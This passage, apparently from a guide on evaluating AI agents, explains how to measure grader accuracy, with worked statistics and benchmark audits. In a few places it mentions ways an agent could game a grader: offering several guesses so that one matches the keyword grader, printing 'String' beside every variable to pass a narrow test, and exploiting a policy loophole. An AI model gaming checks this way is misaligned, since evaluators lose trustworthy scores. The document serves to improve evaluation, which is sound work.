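- A lenient grader sends whatever the keyword grader rejects to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, which reads the full output, extracts the intended answer and compares it within 3%.

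A human annotator judged that 72 of the 153 answers matched the stored one, a true score of 47.1%.

| Grader | Matching answers passed (of 72) | Sensitivity (recall) | Non-matching answers passed (of 81) | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, last number | 19 | 26% | 0 | 12.4% |
| Strict, keyword search | 62 | 86% | 0 | 40.5% |
| Lenient | 70 | 97% | 0 | 45.8% |

The last-number rule did badly because the last number was often a step number in LAMBDA's list of suggestions or a confidence level. Keyword search avoids most, but not all, of these mistakes. In one attempt, LAMBDA correctly reported that 0.61 of the loans in a dataset went to people who owned a home or had a mortgage, then displayed the first rows of a table with 55 columns. The keyword grader failed the attempt because it took its answer from the code, using the "2" in a command to round to two decimals, while the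 lenient grader found 0.61.

All three results also depend on a follow-up prompt. When the harness found no number, or more than three candidates, it prompted LAMBDA up to twice to reply with only the number. With these prompts, attempts with a gradable answer rose from 55 to 149, and the lenient grader's sensitivity from 35% to 97%.

The prompt can give the agent a chance to finish its work, although Zheng and Hsu regard it mainly as a reminder about format. In their own example, LAMBDA was asked for the event rate of a Poisson distribution. It first displayed the data and asked which column to use, and it computed the rate only after the first follow-up. An evaluator who adds these turns is therefore measuring a slightly different task. The 35% is also hard to interpret as a property of the grader, because its false fails include some early replies that contained no answer yet.

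### What zero observed false passes can show

None of the three graders passed any of the 81 non-matching answers, but at the 95% confidence level each grader's true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no false pass in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three, and 3/81 is about 3.7%.

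That rate would hardly matter for LAMBDA, which got almost half the questions right, but it would add three or four false passes to the score of a system that solves only 5 tasks in 100.

Zheng and Hsu apply the rule to precision and report a lower bound of 96%. That bound fits the lenient grader, which passed 70 answers. The last-number grader also had an observed precision of 100%, but it passed only 19 answers, so the rule gives it a lower bound of only about 84%.

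These bounds allow for chance but assume that the human labels are right. One person assigned all the labels, and could see the automated grades while sorting short excerpts, before deciding each label from the full transcript. Knowing that a grader has passed an answer makes it easier to agree. The annotator also used the lenient grader's 3% tolerance, so a false pass caused by that tolerance could not have appeared in the results. For example, the loan question asked for the nearest hundredth, but the annotator and both graders with a working search would have accepted 0.60 instead of 0.61, because the two values are within 2% of each other.

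The keyword grader has another weakness, which LAMBDA had no reason to exploit. It compares the stored answer with the nearest candidate, so an agent that offers three guesses in the right place gets credit if any of them is close. A zero count for an agent that isn't trying this is therefore weak evidence about a model trained against the grader.

Some of the 81 non-matching answers may also have been valid. One question asked for a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis under test is true. LAMBDA computed a one-sided value of 0.006, which counts extreme results in only one direction. The stored answer was the two-sided value, 0.012. Zheng and Hsu call LAMBDA's choice statistically defensible, but both graders and the annotator marked its answer as a non-match.

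If the stored answer is a two-sided p-value of 0.012, a tolerance wide enough to accept the one-sided value of 0.006 would also accept 0.018, which is wrong. The task author could store both valid values, but the grader might then pass an agent that meant to run a two-sided test and forgot to double the result. Asking for a two-sided test in the instruction is safer.

### Correct desktop work that scripts failed

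A grader that inspects the outcome doesn't have to find an answer in a long reply, but it can still reject valid outcomes. OSWorld-Verified is a benchmark of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, each with its own checking script. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 of the tasks, and it succeeded on 55.9%. They checked every attempt that the scripts had passed and found no false passes. Two annotators, both researchers in the field, then reviewed the attempts that the scripts had failed.

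Among the attempts the scripts failed, one annotator found 37 that were valid and the other found 35, with 34 in common. They flagged 38 different attempts in total and agreed on 34 of them, or 89.5%. Attempts they disagreed on remained fails. If the 55.9% is the scripts' own figure, these counts imply about 202 script passes and 236 valid attempts, a true success rate of about 65%. The scripts would then have passed about 86% of valid attempts (their sensitivity), and roughly one in five of their fails would be wrong.

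The team stood to benefit from this result because they were testing their own model-based grader. Its precision was 79.2% when measured against the scripts and 94.0% when measured against the human labels. But their examples are specific enough for a reader to judge, and Cui and colleagues cite earlier reports of false fails in the same benchmark.

In the first example, the task was to change Chrome's language to Korean. The agent used shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the grading script marked the attempt as a failure. A looser check that tested only whether Chrome appears in Korean would also pass an agent that had opened it in Korean once without changing the setting. The grader should check that the new language remains after a restart, however the agent set it.

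Another task was to identify a photograph of Mount Hua, in China, and rename the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script's accepted names included "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", but not this one. Adding it to the list is safe, but accepting any name that contains "Hua" would also admit Huangshan, a different mountain.

The last example is less clear. The agent had to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B, and it used column D while the script checked only C. Cui and colleagues blame an ambiguous description, but many people would expect the new column to be next to the existing ones, and a reviewer could reasonably fail a table with a gap in it. This is closer to an edge case than to a plain false fail, and naming the column in the instruction would remove the ambiguity.

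### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

Coding benchmarks often take their tests from software projects. SWE-bench Verified uses problems that users reported in open-source Python projects and developers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs tests that came with the developers' fix, which are hidden from the agent, and tests that check whether the rest of the program still works.

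The developers' tests suited their own fix, so another correct fix may fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) distinguishes narrow tests, which enforce implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need, from wide tests, which check for functionality that the problem description doesn't mention. Both kinds cause correct fixes to fail. Among 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed, the audit classed 35.5% as having narrow tests and 18.8% as having wide ones.

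The tests for the task pylint-4551 can reject a correct fix. A user reported that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignored Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show "something like" a : String. The developers' fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and their test file begins by importing it, but the user's report never mentions that name. If an agent fixes the diagram without defining a function by that name, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

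Adding the name to the instruction would make the test fair, but it would also hint at how to structure the fix. A better test would run pyreverse on several small classes with variables of different types and inspect the diagrams. With only one example, an agent could pass by printing "String" beside every variable.

The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide because they check for fixes that the task description doesn't request. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function nthroot_mod finds numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers fixed this together with two other reported problems, and their tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description includes only the report about the missing root. OpenAI found that models often made the requested repair correctly and then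 failed the tests for the other two problems.

Here the author can either add the other two reports to the description, which makes the task larger, or remove their tests. Removing the tests keeps the task as described, but they might also have caught careless fixes, so someone should first confirm that the remaining tests still reject plausible wrong fixes.

### Grading the outcome or the path

The Chrome script and the pylint tests both reject work because of how the agent did it. Anthropic says that evaluators are often tempted to require specific tool calls in a set order, and that this makes graders brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. It usually recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took. A grader for the shop task should accept 48.37 whether the agent computed it with a script, a spreadsheet or a database query.

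This advice doesn't apply when the path is part of the requirement. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a result by running the code, so an agent that copies the right number from a file in the paper's folder has failed, but an outcome check can't detect this. Other steps matter because they protect someone. Anthropic's sample grader for a customer-service refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The database would record the refund even if the agent had skipped the identity check. The sample also sets a limit of ten turns, which is reasonable if the customer's time matters.

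In such cases the grader can check only the step that matters. For the refund, it should confirm that a successful identity check came before the payment. A grader that only looked for a call to the identity tool would also pass an agent that paid after the check showed that the details didn't match.

The instruction or the agent's policy must also state any step that the grader requires. Another of Anthropic's samples, for fixing a login fault, requires the agent to run the project's tests. An agent that fixed the fault correctly without running them would fail, which is fair only if someone had told it to run them. Anthropic uses the sample to show the available graders and says that most coding evaluations need only unit tests and a rubric for code quality.

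An outcome check can also be too strict about which outcome counts as success. In τ²-bench, for example, Opus 4.5 failed the flight-booking task although it had used a policy loophole to the customer's benefit. Whether the fail was wrong depends on whose interests the task represents. If the policy permits the booking, there is a good case for a pass because the agent followed the rules it was given, but an airline that had overlooked the loophole might disagree.

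A grader that accepted any outcome better for the customer would also pass agents that break the airline's rules to please customers. "Better" is easier to define in ERP-Bench, where it means a cheaper plan that still meets every constraint. The flight booking has no such agreed measure, so someone has to read the attempt, decide whether the policy should allow it, and either close the loophole or add the new booking to the accepted outcomes.

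## How is a grader's agreement with experts measured?

Evaluators measure agreement by having experts label a sample of real attempts and comparing the experts' verdicts with the grader's. Known-answer tests can't replace this comparison because agents' own mistakes can be harder to spot than planted ones, as Poeltl and colleagues found with their judge.

### From choosing attempts to reweighting

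Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 attempts at tasks like the shop task. The grader passed 900 of them, and the evaluator can afford to have experts label 100 attempts.

The attempts should come from the same systems and tasks that the grader will be used on, because a grader that does well on one kind of answer may do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges on several sets of labelled answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, where the labels record experts' preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th on JudgeBench, where they record whether answers are correct.

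A random sample of 100 would contain only about 10 attempts that the grader marked as fails. The evaluator therefore over-samples the rarer verdict, here by drawing 50 passes and 50 fails, and adds any known edge cases. If two graders have marked the same attempts, it also helps to over-sample those on which they disagree. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) chose 120 of 2,160 customer-service attempts on τ²-bench based partly on how several automated graders had disagreed about them.

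The experts then label the attempts without seeing the grader's verdict. Im's two labellers received the company's policy, the customer's situation, the transcript and the changes the agent made to the database. They didn't see which model had produced the attempt, what any grader had decided, or the benchmark's reference answer. The labellers were Im and a colleague, so they were less independent than two outsiders would have been. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a weaker procedure, in which a reviewer checked 272 items by hand against the recorded automated verdicts and confirmed 96% of them. Because the reviewer could see the verdicts, that figure is probably a little high.

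Evaluators usually reword a judge's rubric after seeing where its grades differ from the experts'. Agreement on those attempts then looks better than it will on new ones, so evaluators should tune the rubric on one part of the labelled set and report agreement on the other. All attempts at a given task should go in the same part, or the judge will be tested on tasks that were used to tune it.

Finally, the evaluator reweights the results to the true mix of attempts. The counts below are invented.

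| | Labelled | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed (900 attempts) | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Grader failed (100 attempts) | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Within the sample, the grader passed 5 of the 45 invalid attempts, or 11%. But each labelled pass represents 18 attempts, and each labelled fail only 2. Weighting the labels accordingly gives 90 invalid attempts among the passes and 80 among the fails, so the grader passed 90 of 170 invalid attempts, or 53%. Agreement changes little, from 85% to 89%. Anyone who samples by the grader's verdict without weighting the results can badly underestimate the false-pass rate.

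*Hippo* (2026) uses a judge to sort web agents' successes into genuine and lucky ones. The audit of this judge sampled 200 traces, 20 of each kind from each of five websites. The judge agreed with the human labels on 94.3% of the 194 traces counted, a figure that the paper says describes only the audit sample. The audit excluded the other six, five because the two annotators disagreed and one because the case was inconclusive. Counting all six as errors would lower agreement to 91.5%.

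### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of attempts on which the grader and the expert give the same verdict. Across 13 healthcare studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), model judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Percentage agreement means little unless we also know how often the experts passed an answer. If they passed 85 of 100 answers, a grader that passes everything would agree with them 85% of the time.

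Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the chance agreement, which is how often the grader and the expert would agree if each gave verdicts at random while keeping their own pass rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is the score of the grader that passes everything.

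The table compares two invented studies of 100 attempts each. In one, most attempts are valid. In the other, half are.

| | Mostly valid | Half valid |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 80 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 40 |
| Only the grader passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the expert passes | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| κ | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Valid answers rejected | 5 of 85 (6%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Invalid answers passed | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

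In the mostly valid study, the grader passes 90 attempts and the expert 85. By chance they would both pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of attempts and both fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so p_e is 0.78. Then κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. In the half-valid study, p_e is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50, and κ = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

### Why kappa depends on the pass rate

Some of the gap between 0.32 and 0.70 reflects a real difference between the graders, since the one in the study with mostly valid answers passes two-thirds of the invalid ones. The rest comes from the difference in the share of valid answers. To isolate that effect, we can take a grader that passes 90% of valid answers and fails 80% of invalid ones, and change only that share.

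| Share of answers that are valid | Agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 85% | 88.5% | 71% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 89.5% | 83% | 0.39 |

The grader is the same in every row, yet its agreement rises while its κ falls by almost half. When nearly every answer is valid, two raters agree most of the time by chance, so the denominator of κ, 1 − p_e, becomes small and a few errors lower κ sharply.

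Percentage agreement can rise without any rise in κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Im's two labellers judged whether agents had complied with company policy. After they met to settle the criterion, their agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, but κ stayed at 0.306 because both had become more likely to call an attempt compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

Percentage agreement can also be much higher than κ because the two figures cover different sets of answers. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded κ by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. Their best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a κ of 0.51. The percentage leaves out answers that the human labelled a tie, while κ apparently includes them. If the three labels are roughly equally common, chance agreement is about one-third, and a κ of 0.51 corresponds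 to about 67% agreement. Ties therefore probably explain much of the gap, and readers should check that both figures cover the same answers.

### Reporting both error rates

Like percentage agreement, κ doesn't show which way a grader errs. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less than one that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its agreement works out at about 82%, so ranking judges by agreement would place it below judges that missed most of the invalid feedback.

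Two judges in Im's study have almost identical agreement but make opposite kinds of errors. Im reports errors as shares of all attempts, and the table converts them to shares of the valid and invalid attempts, using the estimate that 56.8% of attempts handled the customer's request correctly.

| Judge | Agreement | Invalid attempts passed | Valid attempts failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, without the policy | 58.4% | 92% | 3% |
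| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 73.7% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 58.0% | 0% | 74% |

GPT-4.1-mini passed nearly everything. GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly balanced until Im added the company's policy to its prompt, and then it failed most of the good work. GPT-5.6 Sol also read full transcripts, while GPT-4.1-mini read shortened ones, but giving GPT-4.1-mini the full transcripts made little difference. A team that knew only the 58% figure couldn't tell whether its scores were far too high or far too low.

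GPT-4.1-mini also gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an attempt twice. This consistency is not evidence of accuracy. Norman and colleagues found two judges with a repeatability above 0.95 that still favoured answers based on whether they came first or second.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing between judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 64% in the mostly valid study above and 85% in the half-valid one, and it doesn't change with the share of valid attempts as long as the two error rates stay the same. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 answers broke a safety rule. A judge that caught 57% of the violations had higher plain accuracy than one that caught 76%, because the stricter judge raised more false alarms among the many harmless answers. The stricter judge had higher balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives the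 two kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit the purpose, so sensitivity and specificity should be reported beside it. Evaluators also need these two rates to correct a score for the grader's errors, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* does.

The simplest way to report all this is to print the four counts. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that scan code for faults, prints them for a judge with three grading stages and two scanning tools. Over 600 verdicts, the judge and the human majority both passed 311 and both failed 245, the judge alone passed 23, and the humans alone passed 21. A reader can use these counts to confirm the reported κ of 0.85 and calculate a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%. The counts for each stage and tool also show that the false-pass rate ranged from 3% (2 of 72) to 19% (7 of 37), a variation that isn't visible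 in the pooled figures.

### Graded scales and several raters

Many graders give marks instead of a pass or fail. Plain κ treats every difference between marks as equally serious. Weighted kappa charges more for larger ones:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A miss of two levels counts twice as much as a miss of one with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. Suppose two graders mark 100 attempts as 0, 1 or 2, and each matches the expert on 80. The first grader's 20 misses are all by one level. The second grader's are all by two, with 10 attempts marked 2 that deserved 0 and 10 marked 0 that deserved 2. The expert and both graders each give 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos.

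| | Misses by one level | Misses by two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Plain κ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Linear-weighted κ | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Quadratic-weighted κ | 0.83 | 0.33 |

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic-weighted κ to evaluate a judge that scores the structure of a proposed law, because exact agreement treats a score that is one level off the same as one that is several levels off. The judge's weighted κ against the combined labels of five experts was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts.

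Both sets of weights are appropriate only if the steps on the scale are evenly spaced. They are not evenly spaced if, for example, the step from 0 to 1 separates useless work from usable work and the step from 1 to 2 reflects only polish. If a cut-off later turns the marks into passes and fails, a one-level error across the cut-off turns a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass, so the evaluator should also report the two-by-two table at that cut-off.

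Cohen's kappa also requires exactly two raters who have both labelled every attempt. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and skips missing labels, though it drops attempts with only one label because that label can't be compared with another. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between labels of the same attempt, and D_e is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the labels among the attempts. Disagreement can be measured with graded distances like those in weighted kappa. For the mostly valid study above, α is 0.32, the same as κ to two decimals.

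Alpha treats raters as interchangeable because it pools all their labels to estimate chance agreement. This is reasonable for a panel of experts but not when the grader is included, because a single alpha then mixes disagreements among the experts with disagreements between the experts and the grader. Skipping missing labels is harmless only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to the answer. If experts leave the hardest attempts blank, alpha will be too high.

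### What correlation hides

Some studies report the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts', which measures whether the two rise and fall together. If an expert gives five attempts 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the grader gives them 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every mark from the grader is two points too high. With a pass mark of 7, the expert passes one attempt and the grader passes three.

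*Catching One in Five* (2026) says that work of this kind tests whether the judge ranks as a human would, but not what the judge misses. Agreement on ranking is enough if the only purpose is to order systems by their average mark and the grader is equally generous to all of them, but it is not enough for measuring a pass rate.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) used correlation as a first filter for 54 model judges. Of these, 36 reached the required 0.80, but only 27 of those reached the top tier on Cohen's kappa, a measure of their agreement with human annotators. Kappa penalises scattered errors as well as consistent generosity, so the other nine weren't necessarily too generous. The average difference between the grader's marks and the experts' is a more direct check for generosity. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports this difference alongside the correlations, and its judge's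 average was within 0.02 of the human average on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How many labels are enough to find an error rate

By the rule of three, a grader that makes no errors in n cases could still have an error rate of up to about 3/n. This upper bound is 5% for 60 cases and 1% for 300. A single error in 60 cases raises the bound from 5% to nearly 8%.

For the false-pass rate, n is the number of invalid answers in the sample. To include 60 of them, a random sample needs about 400 labels if 15% of attempts are invalid, and about 800 if 7.5% are. Labelling more of the answers that the grader failed doesn't help find false passes, because a false pass is an invalid answer that the grader passed. An evaluator can collect more invalid answers by including weaker systems and harder tasks, but the measured rate carries over to the original systems and tasks only if the grader's errors are similar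 on both.

Chance can strongly affect results based on small counts, even when the headline figures look good. In the study with mostly valid answers, the grader passed 10 of 15 invalid ones, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from 38% to 88%. The audit in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* found 96% agreement and a κ of 0.83 on 50 answers, but the humans marked only seven correct. The judge passed six of those seven, which is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 42% to almost 100%. If it had rejected one more of the seven, κ would have fallen to 0.73.

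These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Sixty attempts at ten tasks provide less evidence than 60 attempts at 60 tasks, because a fault in one task's grader affects all the attempts at that task. Im, whose data included 24 attempts at each task, accounted for this by resampling whole tasks to compute intervals. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini's agreement of 58.4% was 47.9% to 68.7%.

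### A model judge and coded checks on the same web tasks

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) show how much a small, well-chosen sample can add to a large automatic comparison. They built MiniWeb, a set of 65 imitation websites with 369 tasks, and graded every attempt twice, once with coded checks on the log of requests that reached the server and once with a model judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was given the log, the screenshots and a rubric.

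The judge and the coded checks agreed on 93.1% of 3,689 attempts by ten agents, with a κ of 0.85. The judge passed 201 attempts that the coded checks failed, and the coded checks passed 52 that the judge failed. The judge was evidently more lenient, but these numbers don't establish which grader was right.

A person labelled 120 attempts without seeing either grader's verdict. The sample came from 3,759 attempts on a slightly earlier version of the tasks, and the graders had disagreed on half of the sampled attempts.

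| Graders' verdicts | All attempts | Audited | Passed by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 3 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 34 |
| Only the coded checks pass | 81 | 24 | 19 |

When the graders differed, the one that passed the attempt was usually right. The person sided with the judge on 34 of the 36 attempts that only the judge had passed, and with the coded checks on 19 of the 24 that only they had passed. (The published table also counts the judge as right on 7 of those 24, which adds up to 26. The discrepancy changes the overall accuracy figures by only about 0.2 percentage points.)

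In the raw sample, the judge was right on about 82% of attempts and the coded checks on 65%. These figures are low because the sample was full of hard cases. Reweighting the sample to match the true mix of cases raises accuracy to 92.2% for the judge (κ = 0.84) and 88.9% for the coded checks (κ = 0.77). Both had scored above 98% on known-answer tests built from recordings of people doing the tasks, so here too the agents' real attempts were harder to grade.

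The three valid attempts that both graders failed make up 10% of their group, which scales up to about 226 attempts, almost as many as the 268 on which the graders disagreed. Comparing the graders with each other could not have revealed these errors, because both graders made them. With these included, the judge passed about 83% of valid attempts and the coded checks about 76%, while each passed under 1% of invalid ones. Nearly all the errors were false fails, the opposite of what Im found for GPT-4.1-mini.

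Those rates are rough. Finding three out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 27% of the group, which is the main reason the interval for the judge's accuracy runs from 84.5% to 98.1%. All 30 of the joint passes checked were clean, but up to about 10% of joint passes, or 120 attempts, could still be invalid. A further 100 labels would be most useful on attempts where the graders agreed.

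The audit also found eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary requirement, including a check that let an agent join a meeting without the passcode. Pham-Dinh and colleagues fixed these and later corrected more of the coded checks, so the 88.9% is for an older version of the checks than the one they used for their published results.

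## What if the experts disagree with each other?

An evaluator who compares a grader with experts assumes that the experts are right, but experts often reach different verdicts on the same attempt. Im's two labellers, for instance, at first agreed on only 65% of attempts. How the evaluator should respond to a disagreement depends on its cause.

### Slips, vague criteria and defensible verdicts

| Cause | Example | Response |
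|---|---|---|
| A slip | One expert misreads 43.87 as 48.37 and passes it | Relabel the attempt |
| A vague criterion | The rubric requires a "clear" closing message, and only one expert thinks that includes naming the currency | Rewrite the criterion, then relabel every attempt it affects |
| More than one defensible verdict | A research summary omits one relevant study, and the experts differ on whether it is still comprehensive | Keep both labels, or drop the case |

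A criterion can be unclear in two ways, and better wording can usually fix both. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls an instruction ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker wants, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". The shop task is ambiguous because it doesn't mention cancelled orders, and the word "clear" is vague.

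An evaluator can find the cause of a disagreement by asking each expert for their reasons after both have labelled the attempt independently. An expert who made a mistake will usually withdraw their verdict. If the experts read the same criterion differently, the criterion needs rewriting. If they agree on what the criterion means and what the agent did but still reach different verdicts, both verdicts are probably defensible.

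Settling such disagreements is called adjudication. The two experts may discuss the case, or a third may decide it, preferably without seeing the grader's verdict. The evaluator should keep the original labels, because they show how often experts disagree before adjudication.

Adjudication can also make a grader look better than it is. Suppose a grader and an expert agree on 90 of 100 attempts. The evaluator asks the expert to look again at the other ten, and the expert changes four verdicts to match the grader's. Agreement rises to 94%, and it could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the 90 attempts on which they already agreed. Relabelling a random sample of those 90 would make the check fairer. Dropping contested cases also makes the grader look better than it is, since such cases will still come up when the grader is used, so the evaluator should report how many were dropped.

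### Anthropic's two-expert test and the "Unknown" verdict

Evaluators can prevent many disagreements by checking for them before running any agents. They can use Anthropic's test for a good task, which is that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict. The experts have to work separately because a discussion can hide an unclear instruction. Anthropic notes that two engineers who read the same specification may disagree about how to handle edge cases, and that the team has to choose when it writes the evaluation.

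A single agreement between two experts is weak evidence, however. If experts would split 80 to 20 on an attempt, two drawn at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With an even split, they will still agree half the time. The test is more informative when the pair labels several different attempts at each task, including some unusual ones, because two experts may agree on every ordinary flight booking but differ on one that uses a loophole.

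Anthropic applies the same standard to the rubrics of model judges, since vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. It suggests writing a structured rubric for each dimension of the task and giving each dimension to a separate judge. This also makes disagreements easier to diagnose, because an evaluator can't tell from a single overall mark whether an expert and a judge differ about accuracy or tone.

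Anthropic also recommends letting a model judge return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict. For example, if the harness cut off a transcript before the agent saved its file, the judge would have no basis for a pass or a fail. An evaluator needs another label to record cases where the judge has all the evidence and finds both verdicts reasonable.

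The evaluator must also decide how to count "Unknown" verdicts. If a judge passes 60 of 100 attempts, fails 30 and returns "Unknown" on 10, the score is 60% when unknowns count as fails and 67% when the evaluator leaves them out. If a person grades those ten instead, the score could be anywhere from 60% to 70%. A judge that returns "Unknown" on every hard case will look very accurate on the rest, so its accuracy means little without the share of attempts it declined to grade.

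### How forcing one verdict distorts the choice of judge

Most labelling forms make the expert choose one verdict, even when two seem reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forcing a single choice can lead evaluators to select the wrong automated judge. They call a case indeterminate if its criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that a rater may consider more than one rating correct.

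People and models may grade an attempt differently when either a pass or a fail is defensible. Suppose experts label 100 attempts, of which 70 have a clear verdict and 30 are ambiguous in this way. When the form allows only one answer, the experts cautiously fail all 30. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Clear attempts judged correctly (of 70) | Verdict on the 30 indeterminate attempts | Agreement with the experts' forced choices | Verdicts the experts consider reasonable |
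|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | Pass | 70% | 100% |
| Judge B | 56 | Fail | 86% | 86% |

An evaluator who relied on the forced choices would pick judge B, which made all 14 real mistakes. Judge A lost 30 points only because it broke ties in the other direction.

The alternative is to ask each rater to list every reasonable verdict. Guerdan and colleagues call this list a response set. For a pass-or-fail task, the possible sets are "pass", "fail" and "pass or fail". An evaluator can get the same information from an ordinary form by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

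An earlier version of the work, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out why forced choices lose information. For each item, let θ* be the distribution of response sets that careful raters would give, E the chances that a slip changes one set into another, and F the chances that a rater picks each verdict from a given set. The distribution of forced choices is then

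O = F(Eθ*)

Very different opinions can produce the same O. If 60% of experts choose "pass", perhaps 60% think only a pass is right and 40% think only a fail is, or perhaps all of them think either verdict is fine and 60% happened to choose "pass". A judge that answers "pass" contradicts 40% of the experts in the first case and none in the second. The model assumes that all raters have the same slip rates and choose in the same way among the verdicts they find acceptable, which is doubtful for a panel that mixes specialists with generalists.

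In experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The typical loss was smaller, and the comparison depends on accepting response sets as the better standard. The problem is likely to matter most for properties such as toxicity or helpfulness, which are among their examples. It should matter less when an agent has to save 48.37 in a file, because few attempts will have two defensible verdicts.

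Evaluators who use response sets still have to set a cut-off for what counts as a pass, such as at least half of the experts including "pass" in their sets. Guerdan and colleagues describe the cut-off as a policy decision. If 50 of the 70 clear attempts in the example are valid, the agent scores 50% when all the indeterminate attempts count as fails and 80% when they all count as passes. Forced choices would have produced a single score of 50% and hidden this range.

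### How far human disagreement limits a grader

Even when every case has one right verdict, experts' mistakes limit how often a grader can agree with them. Suppose each expert is right on 90% of pass-or-fail verdicts and their errors are independent. Two experts will agree 82% of the time, either because both are right (81%) or because both are wrong (1%). A perfect grader will agree with either expert only 90% of the time. If a grader agrees with one expert on 88% of attempts, and its errors are independent of that expert's, its accuracy is 97.5%, since 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.88.

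In this example, a good grader agrees with an expert more often than a second expert does, so agreement between humans is not a strict ceiling, but it does indicate what to expect. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that nobody can tell whether a judge's score is good or poor without knowing how well people do by the same measure. Here, only a grader that copied the expert's mistakes could meet a requirement of 95% agreement with a single expert.

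Taking the majority verdict of several experts reduces the effect of slips. With three such experts, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect grader would agree with it that often. But this calculation assumes that any outvoted expert is wrong. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) object in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that majority labels leave out what individual raters contribute.

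Suppose four general programmers pass an agent's repair to a login page, but a security specialist fails it because the new code writes passwords to a log. The majority label is "pass", the same as if all five had approved. An automated grader that fails the repair for logging passwords is then marked wrong. Publishing the split would at least show that the reviewers disagreed, and an adjudicator who read the specialist's reason would probably overturn the majority label.

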